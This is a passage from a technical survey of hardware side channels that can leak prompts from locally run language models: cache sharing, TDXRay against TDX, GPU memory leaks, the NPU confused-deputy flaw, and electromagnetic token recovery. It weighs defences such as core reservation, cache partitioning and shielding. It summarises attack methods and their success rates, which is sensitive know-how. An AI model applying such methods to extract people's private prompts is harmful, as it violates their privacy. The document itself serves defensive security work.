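SMT matters because it lets an untrusted program share the model's L1 cache. Weiss and colleagues also tried their method on the last-level cache, which an attacker could use without sharing a core, but found it impractical because that cache was too large to check in the few microseconds available.

Many computers don't have SMT, including those with Apple's chips and several of Intel's newer lines, such as the Core Ultra 200S desktop processors. Weiss and colleagues list 638 Intel processors from 2015 to 2024 that have it. From the 12th generation onwards, Intel's mixed designs provide it only on the fast performance cores, not on the slower efficiency cores. If a graphics card runs the model's layers, the owner can move the server's light CPU work to efficiency cores with little loss of speed. Groups of these cores often share a second-level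 cache, though, so some measurable contention remains.

Weiss and colleagues put the performance loss from disabling SMT at 25–35%, but this figure comes from a 2019 article on the hardware review site TechSpot, and the article predates local language models. InventiveHQ's more recent and more relevant test ran the 3-billion-parameter model with llama.cpp on an Intel Core i7-8700, a six-core desktop processor from 2017 with SMT, and varied the number of threads.

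| Threads | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.76 |
| 6 (one per core) | 11.57 |
| 8 | 13.0 |
| 12 (two per core) | 12.69 |

The best result with no more than one thread per core is about 10% below the best result overall, so a 300-token answer would take 25.5 seconds instead of 23. This slowdown is only an estimate, because SMT was on throughout the test and the figures come from one old machine. The small difference between four and six threads may be noise.

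A modest slowdown from disabling SMT is plausible, because memory bandwidth largely limits decoding speed. At 13 tokens a second, decoding with a 2 GB model reads about 26 GB of data every second, and a second thread on the same core adds no memory bandwidth. Prefill does more arithmetic for each byte it reads, so it could slow by a different amount, which InventiveHQ did not measure separately. If the layers run on a graphics card, disabling SMT should hardly affect the model's speed.

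Turning off SMT may slow the owner's other software more than it slows the model. In *SMT Remains Very Advantageous For 5th Gen AMD EPYC Performance*, Larabel (2025) compared a range of multi-threaded programs on a 64-core server processor with SMT on and off, and concluded that SMT still offers a large performance advantage. Someone who spends the day compiling code therefore has more reason to keep SMT on than someone who mostly chats with a model. On Linux, an administrator can turn SMT off without rebooting, so it can be disabled just for a sensitive session.

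**Core scheduling**, available in Linux since version 5.14 (2021), avoids this choice. The kernel attaches a label called a cookie to the model's threads and lets two threads share a core at the same time only if their cookies match. The model's own threads can still share cores, which preserves the benefit of running eight threads on six cores. If no matching thread is ready, the kernel leaves the other half of the core idle, and other programs have to wait or run on another core. The slowdown therefore depends on how busy the machine is.

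Core scheduling has a weakness when everything runs under one account. A program can copy another program's cookie if it passes the same permission check that governs access to performance counters. A hostile program under the user's account could therefore copy the model's cookie and share a core with the model. Running the model under a separate account prevents this.

Two programs can also take turns on one core. When a graphics card runs the layers, for example, the server's CPU thread converts a token to text and then sleeps until the next token is ready. While it sleeps, another program can run on the same core and examine what remains in the L1 cache. Switching programs disturbs the cache and makes this measurement noisier, but neither core scheduling nor disabling SMT prevents it. Reserving whole cores for the model does prevent it. Linux can confine all other programs to the remaining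 cores, and an ordinary program can't override that limit. One reserved core may be enough when the model runs on a graphics card, but when it runs on the CPU, every core reserved for it is unavailable to the rest of the system. All cores still share the last-level cache unless the hardware can partition it.

### What containers and virtual machines separate

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the file system, network and process list, but it still uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, under the control of a program called a hypervisor. A confidential VM adds a trusted execution environment, in which the processor encrypts the VM's memory so that the hypervisor and the machine's administrator can't read it.

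| | Container | Virtual machine | Confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides files and memory from ordinary programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends sharing of file pages | Not always | Yes, unless the host merges identical pages | Yes |
| Keeps others out of the core's L1 cache | Only with reserved cores | Only with reserved cores | Only with reserved cores |
| Provides a separate last-level cache | No | No | No |
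| Hides memory contents from the administrator | No | No | Yes |

Programs in separate containers can still share memory pages. Two containers built from the same image often use the same library file, and the system then keeps one copy of the library's code in memory. Anyone who relies on a container to prevent this sharing should build the model's image separately or give the model a private copy of the library.

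Virtual machines (VMs) isolate software much better, but they run on the same processor. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that cloud customers whose VMs run on the same host share its last-level cache, and they note that leaks across VMs can take seconds or minutes. Amazon offers customers dedicated first- and second-level caches, or a dedicated machine at extra cost. On a laptop, a VM also reserves memory for a second operating system, and it can be difficult to get full speed from the graphics card inside the VM.

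Daneshmand and colleagues propose detecting attacks from inside the VM. Their system adds a thread to the protected program. The thread repeatedly reads the program's sensitive addresses and checks whether something has evicted them from the cache. The system detected at least 99.72% of attacks on their own test machines, with false alarms in at most 0.13% of cases, and slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by up to 2.47%. The method would be harder to apply to a language model on a CPU, because the model moves gigabytes of weights through the caches for every token and so constantly evicts its own tables, which could look like an attack. It is more likely to work if the layers run on a graphics card.

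### When the host itself is hostile

A trusted execution environment blocks the administrator's direct access to the model's memory, so side channels become the administrator's main way to extract information. Intel excludes such leaks from the threats that TDX, its version for virtual machines, is meant to stop, and leaves software developers to prevent them.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this exclusion matters for language models. The researchers ran llama.cpp inside a TDX virtual machine and acted as a host with full control of the hypervisor. The host couldn't read the VM's memory, but it could temporarily block pages of that memory and see which one the VM tried to use next. It could then time accesses to find out which cache lines within the page were in use.

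The attack targets the tokenizer's dictionary lookups, which reveal the tokens in the prompt. It requires the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. It should also work when a graphics card runs the model's layers, since tokenization normally stays on the CPU.

| Result from one observation of each prompt | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
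| Questions recovered perfectly, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Invented personal profiles with all card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Hornetz and colleagues used another language model to remove leftover fragments from the recovered questions. For the profiles, they counted a detail as recovered only if it appeared exactly in the raw output. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 milliseconds with Gemma, a delay few users would notice.

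These rates apply once the host has located the dictionary entries. For Llama, this took about 4,000 prompts and six hours, and the host would have to repeat the search each time the server restarted. Hornetz and colleagues also describe faster methods. Requiring a key to submit prompts would hinder this search, provided the host can't obtain one.

TDX is a feature of Intel's server processors, so this attack matters more to a clinic that rents an edge server than to a person with a laptop. Intel's older enclave technology, SGX, also worked on laptops, but Intel dropped it from newer consumer processors around 2021.

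Hornetz and colleagues tested a remedy that is useful on any machine because it hides the dictionary lookups that the previous section left exposed. They stored the dictionary in a data-oblivious map, where every lookup produces the same kind of access pattern. Each token took 52 to 369 times as long to look up, but still only microseconds. At 10 microseconds per token, looking up the tokens in a 2,000-token letter would take 20 milliseconds, which is trivial next to the time for prefill.

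The map's entries must have a fixed maximum length. A limit of 32 bytes excludes 3,976 of Llama's 128,256 tokens, but these made up only 0.0018% of the tokens in a collection of Wikipedia articles. The tokenizer would have to split words that used them into smaller pieces. A limit of 8 bytes would affect 10% of tokens, which makes it too short. The map hides which entry each lookup reads but not the number of lookups, which can vary with the text, so a developer who wants complete protection has to pad that number too.

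### Trusted hardware on phones and small boards

Most phones already contain a trusted execution environment. Arm's TrustZone divides the processor's time between a normal world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which has memory that the normal world can't read. Manufacturers have mainly used the secure world for cryptographic keys and copy-protected video, which need far less memory than a language model.

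A design that puts a model in the secure world has to deal with this difference in size. If a phone with 8 GB of memory permanently reserves 2 GB for the model, only 6 GB is left for everything else. If it releases the memory between conversations, it has to load and decrypt the weights each time, which at 1 GB per second would delay the first word by two seconds. Loading the next layer while the processor works on the current one can hide part of this delay. The secure world must also either take control of the phone's AI accelerator for each request or run the model much more slowly without it. Such a design also depends on the phone's manufacturer, because users can't normally install software in the secure world.

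Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) creates protected virtual machines called realms, which can be much larger than a typical secure world and run ordinary software. Hornetz and colleagues describe it as at an early stage, with no publicly available hardware. Researchers therefore have to estimate the overhead of running a model in a realm using simulators and substitute hardware, so their figures are a weak basis for choosing a product.

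Both designs protect the contents of memory from a compromised operating system and help a company keep its model weights secret. Neither by itself makes running time or memory accesses independent of the input, and TrustZone's two worlds generally share caches. A model protected this way therefore still needs fixed-size inputs and oblivious lookups.

### A dedicated device

The strictest separation is to run the model on a dedicated machine with no untrusted software. A hostile program on the user's laptop then shares no core, cache or memory with the model. It can still see what the laptop sends and receives, so the connection needs the same packet padding that an edge server uses. If the laptop holds the documents and displays the answers, malware there can read both directly. For the most sensitive work, the user has to type and read on the dedicated machine.

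The device doesn't have to be new. InventiveHQ's 2017 processor generated 13 tokens a second, or roughly ten words, which is more than twice as fast as most people read. A retired desktop of that age could run a small model without any new hardware. If it idles at 30 watts all year, it uses about 263 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $66 at 25 cents each. Switching it off between sessions saves most of that. A model like lu_zero's needs more than 18 GiB for its weights alone, and a computer with enough memory can cost from several hundred dollars to well over a thousand. Someone also has to install updates on the second machine. Restarting an existing computer from a separate clean drive before sensitive work is a cheaper way to keep the model apart from other software, but it takes a few minutes each time.

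If the machine runs no untrusted programs, the owner can leave SMT on and map the model file as usual. This holds only while the machine stays dedicated. If an agent installs third-party add-ons on it, the model again shares hardware with the kind of process the second machine was meant to exclude.

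## Partitioning caches and accelerators

Most people will run the model on the computer they already have. Even if they reserve cores for it, the cores share the last-level cache. Cache partitioning divides this cache so programs can't evict each other's data. Graphics processors and neural processing units (NPUs, chips built for AI arithmetic) need similar separation when several programs use them.

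### Sets and ways

A cache's sets are like the rows of a grid whose columns are called ways. Each cell holds one 64-byte line, and a line can go in any way of its set. A 16 MB cache with 16 ways therefore has

$$\frac{16\text{ MB}}{16 \times 64\text{ bytes}} = 16{,}384 \text{ sets},$$

and each way holds 1 MB.

Way partitioning assigns columns of the cache, called ways, to programs. To reserve 12 MB for the model, an administrator gives it 12 ways and leaves four for everything else. An observer can still fill its four slots in a set and time them, but the model's data never enters those slots and so no longer evicts the observer's data.

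On Linux, the administrator writes a mask with one bit per cache way, such as 1111111111110000 for the model and 0000000000001111 for everything else. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* describes this interface. Some processors require the ones in a mask to be adjacent.

An administrator can easily confine the model to part of the cache without keeping other programs out of that part. Every program starts in a default group that can use all 16 ways, so after giving the model its own 12-way group, the administrator must also cut the default group to the remaining four. Linux has an exclusive mode that rejects overlapping allocations. Data loaded before the change can stay in ways now assigned to another group until other data replaces it.

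### What a divided cache still reveals

Way-partitioning masks control where the processor places new cache lines, but a program can still read a line that is already in another program's ways. If the programs share memory pages, fast reads of those pages reveal what the model has used, so way partitioning also requires private copies or file permissions that prevent page sharing.

This is a serious limitation because none of the three published attacks that recover text from the token tables relied on evictions from the last-level cache. Two used the shared model file, and the third used the first-level cache. Partitioning the last-level cache would guard against cruder measurements of how much of the cache the model fills, and against a future attack that makes evictions there precise enough to use. For a laptop owner, ending page sharing and separating cores should come first.

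A partition also leaves memory bandwidth shared, so an observer can still infer the timing of requests from slowdowns in its own reads from main memory. On some server processors, the cores share a directory that records which core holds each cache line. *Attack Directories, Not Caches* (Yan et al., 2019) showed that evictions from this directory leak information.

### Processors that support partitioning

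Intel's support page describes its version, Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), as a way to protect important processes or virtual machines "even in a noisy data center environment", which is a performance management goal. The page also lists a known fault in one processor generation that might prevent CAT from restricting where cache lines are placed. A few misplaced lines hardly affect average speed, but an attacker could look for the conditions that cause them. A defender should therefore treat CAT as useful but not as a security guarantee.

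CAT is mainly a server feature. Intel lists support for it in several generations of Xeon processors, starting with the E5 v3 family. Intel says other processors may have some of these features and refers buyers to its product pages. Some 12th-generation Core processors can partition their second-level caches, but only if the computer's firmware enables the option, and many motherboards lack it.

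AMD has an equivalent that uses the same Linux interface. AMD promotes the feature for servers, but Linux also reports it on many Ryzen desktop processors. The Linux kernel documentation gives the flags to look for in the processor's feature list, `cat_l3` for the third-level cache and `cat_l2` for the second.

Arm's counterpart, Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM), is optional, so each chip maker decides which controls to include. Linux also exposes MPAM through resctrl (Horgan, 2026, *arm64*), but the main kernel gained this support only on 15 April 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/drivers/resctrl/mpam_resctrl.c*. Many phones and boards run older kernels from their manufacturers, so their owners may have no standard way to use MPAM even if the hardware supports it.

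| Hardware | What it can divide | Access for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | Last-level cache | Linux resctrl |
| Intel Core | Usually nothing, second-level cache on some models | Linux resctrl, if the firmware allows it |
| AMD EPYC, many Ryzen chips | Last-level cache | Linux resctrl |
| Arm chips with MPAM | Depends on the chip maker | Recent Linux kernels |
| Arm DynamIQ clusters | Shared third-level cache, in up to four groups | No standard Linux interface |
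| Apple M series | Nothing that Apple documents | None |

The DynamIQ feature is older than MPAM and appears in many phones and small boards. Firmware or a hypervisor can configure it, but a phone's owner normally controls neither.

### The cost for a language model

Liu and colleagues (2016) built a security system called *CATalyst* on Intel's cache-partitioning feature and measured average slowdowns of 0.7% and 0.5% on two standard benchmark suites. Neither suite included language models, and there seems to be no published measurement of the slowdown for a local one.

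A rough calculation suggests that restricting the model to part of the cache would slow decoding only slightly. A 2 GB model reads all its weights for every token. If a 16 MB cache kept 16 MB of weights from one token to the next, it would avoid only 0.8% of those reads from memory. A 12 MB partition would avoid 0.6%, and a 4 MB partition 0.2%. Prefill reuses data more, so a small partition could slow it more than it slows decoding.

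Other programs may need the cache more than the model does. A compiler or a browser often returns to data that fits in 16 MB but not in 4 MB. On a machine that mostly generates text, it may be better to reverse the example and give the model four ways and everything else twelve. Neither split lets the two groups evict each other's lines.

### Page colouring

An operating system can divide a cache without special hardware by choosing which memory it gives to each program. It allocates memory in pages, usually 4 KB each. A page's physical address determines which cache sets its lines can use, so the system can sort pages into groups, called colours, that never compete for the same set.

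Dividing the cache's size by its number of ways gives the span of addresses that covers every set once. Dividing that span by the page size gives the number of colours. For a 2 MB cache with 16 ways and 4 KB pages,

$$\frac{\text{cache size}}{\text{ways} \times \text{page size}} = \frac{2\text{ MB}}{16 \times 4\text{ KB}} = 32.$$

Each colour then covers 64 KB of cache and 1/32 of main memory, so the two can't be allocated separately. On an 8 GB board, giving the model 24 colours reserves 1.5 MB of cache and 6 GB of memory. A model that needs 4 GB must have at least 16 colours, even if it would run just as well with less cache.

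Larger pages reduce the number of colours. The Raspberry Pi 5 has a 2 MB shared cache, and its default operating system uses 16 KB pages, which gives eight colours. With 2 MB pages, the formula gives 1/16. A result below two means that the system can't divide the cache, because every page covers every set.

Inference software benefits from 2 MB pages because they reduce the number of address translations it needs. The processor must translate the addresses a program uses into physical ones, and it caches only a limited number of recent translations. Two gigabytes of weights span about 500,000 pages of 4 KB but only about 1,000 pages of 2 MB.

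A dense model might keep large pages for its weights, because it reads every weight regardless of the text. The operating system would put only the token tables and other text-dependent data in small pages with reserved colours. Untrusted programs would have to use small pages too, since even one 2 MB page would give them addresses in the reserved sets. This arrangement needs testing, and it wouldn't suit a mixture-of-experts model, whose weight accesses depend on the text.

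Page colouring can't protect a typical first-level cache. A 32 KB cache with eight ways and 4 KB pages has 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour. Weiss and colleagues point out that on common PC processors, the address bits that select the cache set all lie within the page offset. Moving a table to another page therefore doesn't change which sets it uses. Their detokenization attack uses this cache, so page colouring wouldn't stop it.

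Colouring is also hard to obtain. The standard Linux kernel doesn't offer it, although version 4.20 of the Xen hypervisor (2025) added it for virtual machines on Arm. On Intel processors, an undocumented function spreads addresses over several slices of the last-level cache, so a developer has to check that two colours don't share cache sets.

### Flushing and randomized caches

Programs that take turns on one core need separation in time, which the system can provide by flushing (emptying) the first-level cache before the next program runs. Linux has offered this since version 5.15 (2021) for programs that request it on suitable Intel processors. The administrator has to enable it at boot, and it works only on cores with SMT off, because flushing between turns doesn't protect against a program running on the core at the same time.

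Flushing the cache should add very little delay for a server that wakes up to convert each token into text. A 48 KB cache holds 768 lines. If reloading each line takes 5 nanoseconds, refilling the cache takes about 4 microseconds, or about 80 microseconds per second at 20 tokens a second. The flush also takes time, and can take longer when the cache contains more modified data. To keep this variation from leaking information, a careful implementation waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next program.

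Flushing the last-level cache would be much more disruptive. Refilling 30 MB at 50 GB/s takes 0.6 milliseconds, so 20 flushes per second would take up 1.2% of the time, and every other program would lose its cached data. Flushing also does little against an observer on another core, who can measure evictions while the model is still running.

A core also holds information outside its caches, such as in the power state of the matrix unit discussed under early exit. *GATEBLEED* attributes the leak from this power state to a deliberate power-saving design in Intel's AMX unit, so emptying or partitioning a cache does not remove it. Reserving a core for the model keeps other programs from timing that core's matrix unit.

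Randomized caches use a secret key to map each address to a cache set, so an observer cannot tell from an address which of its own lines compete with a token's row. It has to find them by trial and error. The processor changes the key periodically, and the observer then has to start again.

In *CEASER* (2018), Qureshi estimated a slowdown of about 1% for one randomized cache design. A year later he published a faster way to find cache lines that compete for the same set, so the original design had to change its key much more often to stay safe. Later designs map each address to different sets in different parts of the cache. Even with randomization, an observer can still measure how much of the cache the model occupies, and can still tell from a fast read that a shared line has been used. None of the consumer processors in this comparison offers such a cache, so for now only chip designers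 can use this defense.

### The hardware lottery

Hadad and Guri's cache-miss counts distinguished X-rays from noise on the Intel machine, which has 30 MB of last-level cache, but not on the AMD one, which has 64 MB. They suggest that a user's privacy may therefore depend on a "hardware lottery", and they expect stronger leaks from small edge devices, which have smaller caches. They describe the AMD signal inconsistently, as "not observable" in their table but as weaker in their text.

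The AMD count may not describe the last-level cache. On AMD's Zen processors, the general cache-miss event in Linux counts misses in the second-level cache. Counting third-level misses requires a separate counter, which several cores share and which can't attribute misses to one program. Hadad and Guri don't name the event they used. If it was the general one, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a 30 MB or 64 MB last-level cache. The AMD total was also only about a quarter of the Intel total for the same kind of work. Cache size is unlikely to explain that difference, because the model ran on one core with access to roughly 32 MB.

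Even if cache size matters, a smaller cache doesn't necessarily leak more. Suppose a program repeatedly reads the same 13 MB in sequence to process picture A and 15 MB to process picture B, and the cache always discards its oldest data first. When the data doesn't fit, the cache discards each line just before the program needs it again, so every read misses.

| Cache available | Misses per pass, picture A | Misses per pass, picture B | Difference |
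|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MB | 0 MB | 0 MB | 0 MB |
| 14 MB | 0 MB | 15 MB | 15 MB |
| 12 MB | 13 MB | 15 MB | 2 MB |

The difference is largest when the cache can hold the data for one picture but not for the other. Real caches use more complicated replacement rules, which would smooth out the jump. Pictures of equal size also probably don't need different amounts of data in a dense encoder. But if they do, a small board with a 2 MB cache might miss on nearly everything and show a smaller difference than the Intel desktop did.

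In the same example, a partition that reduced the model's share from 16 MB to 14 MB would stop an observer from measuring evictions, but it would create a new difference in the model's own misses. It would also keep other programs from evicting the model's data, which would make the model's miss count less noisy. Partitioning could therefore help an observer who can read performance counters, even though it blocks one who can't. Nobody seems to have tested this with a language model. Restricting access to the counters before partitioning the cache avoids the risk.

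Way partitioning would also be a good test of the hardware lottery. Hadad and Guri leave the effect of cache size to future work and propose comparing a range of processors, but these would differ in many other ways. A researcher could instead use one processor and change only the model's mask. With a 32 MB, 16-way cache, the mask can limit the model to any of sixteen cache sizes from 2 MB to 32 MB. If the difference between pictures appears and disappears as the mask changes, cache size is the cause.

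### Sharing a graphics processor

Programs usually share a consumer GPU by taking turns. The driver gives each program its own address space, so one can't directly read another's memory. But a program can still detect that its own work takes longer while the model is busy, which reveals when a request starts and ends.

A GPU must also clear its fast on-chip memory between programs. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) found in *LeftoverLocals* that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not, so one program could read data left there by another. On one AMD card, a single query to a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. Fixed-size inputs and oblivious lookups do not prevent this attack, because the observer reads the data itself.

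The remedy for data left in GPU memory is to overwrite it before another program can read it. Apple fixed some of its newer chips, and AMD prepared a driver mode that clears data between programs and stops them from running side by side. AMD said administrators would have to turn the mode on, so installing a driver update may not be enough. An inference engine can also clear the memory at the end of each GPU routine. That adds work to every routine, and a developer has to check that the compiler doesn't remove the clearing code as useless.

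NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) provides stronger separation by dividing a GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own processing units and its own share of the second-level cache, memory and memory bandwidth. NVIDIA introduced MIG for data centres and has extended it to some workstation cards, but GeForce cards, which most people have at home, don't support it.

*TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang et al., 2023) showed that this separation is incomplete. The instances shared a structure that stores recent address translations, and two cooperating programs could use it to pass messages between instances. Spying on a model that isn't cooperating is harder, so this result doesn't show that prompts can leak. The instances also share the card's power supply and its connection to the computer.

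MIG can slow inference considerably. When memory bandwidth limits decoding, an instance with half the card's bandwidth will take about twice as long per token, even if the other half is idle. A clinic that serves several departments from one card may accept this. A workstation user can get better separation without losing speed by keeping untrusted programs off the GPU while the model runs, perhaps by using the processor's integrated graphics for the display.

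### NPUs that act for the wrong program

In May 2026, The New Indian Express reported that researchers could make six of seven tested AI accelerators perform operations for malicious applications that lacked permission to perform them. The report was based on *Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026). The newspaper credited the work to New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, but Danduri's slides are on the website of a security lab at Purdue University.

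This weakness is called the confused deputy problem, in which a component with broad access acts on a request without checking whether the requester has the same access. When an application reads memory directly, the processor checks every address against that application's page table, a list of the memory it may use. An application can instead send the accelerator a command containing an address. If the accelerator can reach that address and nothing checks who sent the command, the accelerator may read or change another program's memory.

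In slides also titled *Speed Kills*, Danduri explains how this happens on an NPU. All processes share one set of NPU page tables, and the NPU has no record of which process issued a command or which memory that process may use. Manufacturers chose this design for speed, because it lets applications send commands with fewer trips through the kernel. Danduri warns that protecting only the kernel's memory would still leave processes exposed to each other.

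Danduri and Machiry examined accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They estimate that more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices are affected. The vendors acknowledged the findings, which are tracked as CVE-2025-66425. Danduri and Machiry showed that such attacks are feasible on six accelerators. The danger to a local model follows from the design, because a hostile program that can use the NPU to read other processes' memory could read a prompt directly instead of inferring it from cache timing.

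Danduri proposes two kinds of repair. The kernel driver could inspect each batch of commands before the NPU receives it, although vendors might have to publish the closed code that builds those commands. Or the NPU's firmware could check with the main processor that a command may use a region of memory before accessing it. Danduri and Machiry tested an on-demand check in a simulator and measured a slowdown of about 15%, though real hardware may differ. If that slowdown applied to a whole language model, a speed of 20 tokens a second would fall to about 17.

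In November 2025, Intel issued an advisory about flaws in some drivers for laptop NPUs that could disclose information or make the device unavailable (Intel, 2025). A second advisory, in May 2026, included escalation of privilege, which means a program gaining rights it shouldn't have (Intel, 2026). Intel rated both as medium severity and released updates. These are ordinary software faults, and installing the updates is the right response.

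On a Linux board, the owner can often reduce the exposure before the vendor fixes the design. Programs normally reach an NPU through a device file, which has permissions like any other file. If only the model's account can open it, programs in other accounts can't send the NPU commands directly. Any background service that accepts NPU work from those programs needs the same restriction. This doesn't slow the model, but the other programs can no longer use the accelerator.

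## Protecting devices from measurement at close range

File permissions, reserved cores and cache partitions all restrict programs. A person who holds a probe next to the chip runs no program on the device, so the operating system has no request to refuse. (Power readings that software can obtain are different, because the system controls access to those sensors.)

### Why a chip's power draw depends on its data

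A processor holds each bit as a voltage in a tiny circuit. Changing the bit charges or discharges that circuit, which takes current, while leaving it unchanged takes hardly any. Suppose an eight-bit register contains 00000000. Writing 00000001 changes one bit and writing 11111111 changes eight, so the second write draws slightly more current. Current also produces a magnetic field. A small loop of wire near the chip converts changes in that field into a voltage, which an oscilloscope can record.

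Large, slow changes in the recording show what kind of work the chip is doing, such as which layer of a model is running. Much smaller changes depend on the numbers the chip is processing. An oblivious table scan therefore doesn't stop an observer at close range, because the numbers it copies still differ from token to token.

Unattended devices are the most exposed to close-range measurement. A self-service kiosk in a clinic may be left alone all night, and a passive measurement leaves no trace in its logs. *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites proposals for running AI models in roadside equipment such as lamp posts.

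### Recovering words from a Raspberry Pi

Alhalawani and colleagues tested this on a Raspberry Pi 5 running Meta's small LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct model in llama.cpp. They told the model to say "hello" followed by one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV", and recorded the magnetic field while it computed the second word. They collected about 2,400 recordings per word and kept 30% for validation and testing. One classifier chose among the 50 words. A second method estimated the model's final hidden state, the 2,048 numbers the model uses to score possible next tokens, and used the estimate to choose among all 128,256 tokens.

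| Recordings per word | Correct among 50 words | Correct among all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Full set | 97.2% | 94.3% |

These rates are for words the attacker has practised on. For 25 other words, the correct token had a median rank of 54 and was among the first 100 in 67% of recordings, but never among the first five. An attacker could not read a word directly from these rankings, but they may be enough to expose a topic. The first version of the method had a median rank of 1,327, so further changes to the training could improve the results again.

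The researchers also reconstructed the prompt from the estimated hidden state, and 88.7% of the reconstructions contained the sensitive word. But every prompt was an instruction to repeat that word, so this is weak evidence that the method could recover a long private question.

The laboratory conditions were favourable to the attack. The probe sat against the underside of the circuit board, directly over the processor, whose clock the researchers had fixed at 1,500 MHz. They modified the program to send a hardware trigger, an electrical signal marking the start of the relevant computation. They used this signal to align both the training and test recordings, but an attacker wouldn't have it. Both sets of recordings came from the same collection, so the results don't show how well the method transfers to another board or day. Alhalawani and colleagues expect pattern matching to replace the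 trigger and better equipment to cope with a changing clock, but they tested neither.

They traced the leak to the final projection onto the vocabulary, where the program multiplies the hidden state $h$ by the vocabulary matrix $W$. When they hid frequencies below 150 MHz from the classifier during the middle third of this step, which corresponds to the multiplications, accuracy fell almost to zero. The program reads all of $W$ for every token, so its memory accesses stay the same and only the values differ. The classifier was given only this step, so earlier layers may leak too.

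### Recovering a model's design from across a room

ModelSpy, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, requires no contact with the device. It uses radio signals that a graphics card's memory clocks and voltage regulators emit constantly. The strength of these signals varies as the model reads and writes memory, and different types of layer produce different patterns. An antenna and a receiver that fit in a backpack can record the signals.

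The researchers tested ModelSpy on five NVIDIA GeForce cards and 260 randomly generated network designs absent from its training data. It assigned the right layer type to 97.6% of the time steps in the signal and correctly estimated 94.0% of layer settings, such as sizes. On one card, the RTX 3060 Ti, accuracy for layer types was 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven. Wood, glass and concrete walls hardly reduced accuracy, but it fell to an average of 70.5% when the training and target cards came from different generations.

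ModelSpy recovers only a model's design, not its weights, the prompt or the answer. If the model is freely downloadable, the attack reveals at most which model is running. A company with a secret design has more to lose, because an attacker can build a similar model and use it to find inputs that fool the original.

Other information does escape at a distance. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) ran the same Meta model on an RTX 4090 and recorded the card's signal from 25 and 100 cm away. They could count the tokens the model generated, at least while the card processed 32 inputs at once. They also found, using a statistical test, that the signal varied with the input, but they recovered no text.

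Horvath and colleagues had some success recovering weights, under generous assumptions. Using 2 million recordings taken through glass at 100 cm, they could narrow down a single weight if the attacker already knew the seven before it. They say that exploiting this leak at a distance is not yet practical. The current evidence for recovering text therefore comes from attacks with a probe touching the board, while a receiver in a backpack across the room mainly puts trade secrets at risk.

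### Locks and enclosures

Near a small source, a magnetic field falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so moving a probe from 5 mm to 50 mm away weakens the signal about a thousandfold. Fields from larger sources, such as cables and long circuit traces, fall more slowly. A locked room or a sturdy case with some space around the board could keep probes far enough away to make the Raspberry Pi attack much harder, without slowing the model.

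A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened the case, but it doesn't weaken the signal. The owner has to inspect the seal to notice, and by then the attacker may have the recordings. For an unattended device, a switch that stops the model when the case opens is more useful. Either measure makes repairs less convenient, and a false alarm may put the device out of service until someone visits it.

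The case has to cover the underside of the board as well as the chip. It should also keep any removable fan or heatsink out of reach, since researchers routinely remove them to get closer to the silicon. An attacker can still practise on a copy of the device, but has to bring the probe to the target device to record private text.

### Shielding and power filters

A metal shield reduces the field that reaches an observer outside it. If it weakens the signal tenfold and the noise in the observer's equipment stays the same, the observer needs 100 times as many recordings for the same certainty. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to solve the problem at a distance. They are less optimistic about close range, where they assume the attacker has unrestricted access to the device and could presumably remove the shield.

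At ModelSpy's frequency of 5 GHz, holes in a metal case affect leakage more than the metal's thickness does. The wavelength is 6 cm, and a slot half that long can radiate well, so the case needs many small ventilation holes instead of one long gap. Cables can also carry the signal out. A complete shield blocks the device's own Wi-Fi, so the device then needs an external antenna or a wired connection.

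An observer can also measure current at the power cable without opening the case. A filter made of capacitors and inductors smooths the rapid changes before they reach the cable. For a simple filter with cut-off frequency $f_c$, the fraction of a variation at frequency $f$ that gets through is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^2}}.$$

A low-pass filter with a 10 kHz cut-off makes a 10 MHz variation in power draw about a thousand times weaker. But a model that produces 20 tokens a second causes a 20 Hz variation, which passes almost unchanged. The filter may hide the words of an answer but not its length. It also does not weaken the electromagnetic field directly above the chip.

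Neither measure adds computation, but they add parts and weight and make cooling harder. There seems to be no published test of how well either prevents the recovery of text from a language model.

Adding interference is less attractive. In ModelSpy's tests, a busy Wi-Fi access point one metre away lowered accuracy in identifying layer types from 97.1% to 88.4%, but at two metres it had almost no effect. Deliberate jamming would also disrupt nearby networks. *Beyond Wireless Security* (2026) proposes hiding real requests among continuous dummy work, using random matrices of the same sizes as the model's layers. Its demonstration on an edge server covered only coarse monitoring, the kind that shows when a model is busy. Dummy work uses power all day, and Xiao and colleagues warn that running it alongside real requests can slow them considerably.

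### Random delays and averaging

The remaining defences change the computation. Most come from research on protecting model weights. The simplest inserts random delays so that the same operation happens at a different moment in each recording. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this to neural networks. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports an overhead of 2.8% to 11% for a layer of 4,096 neurons.

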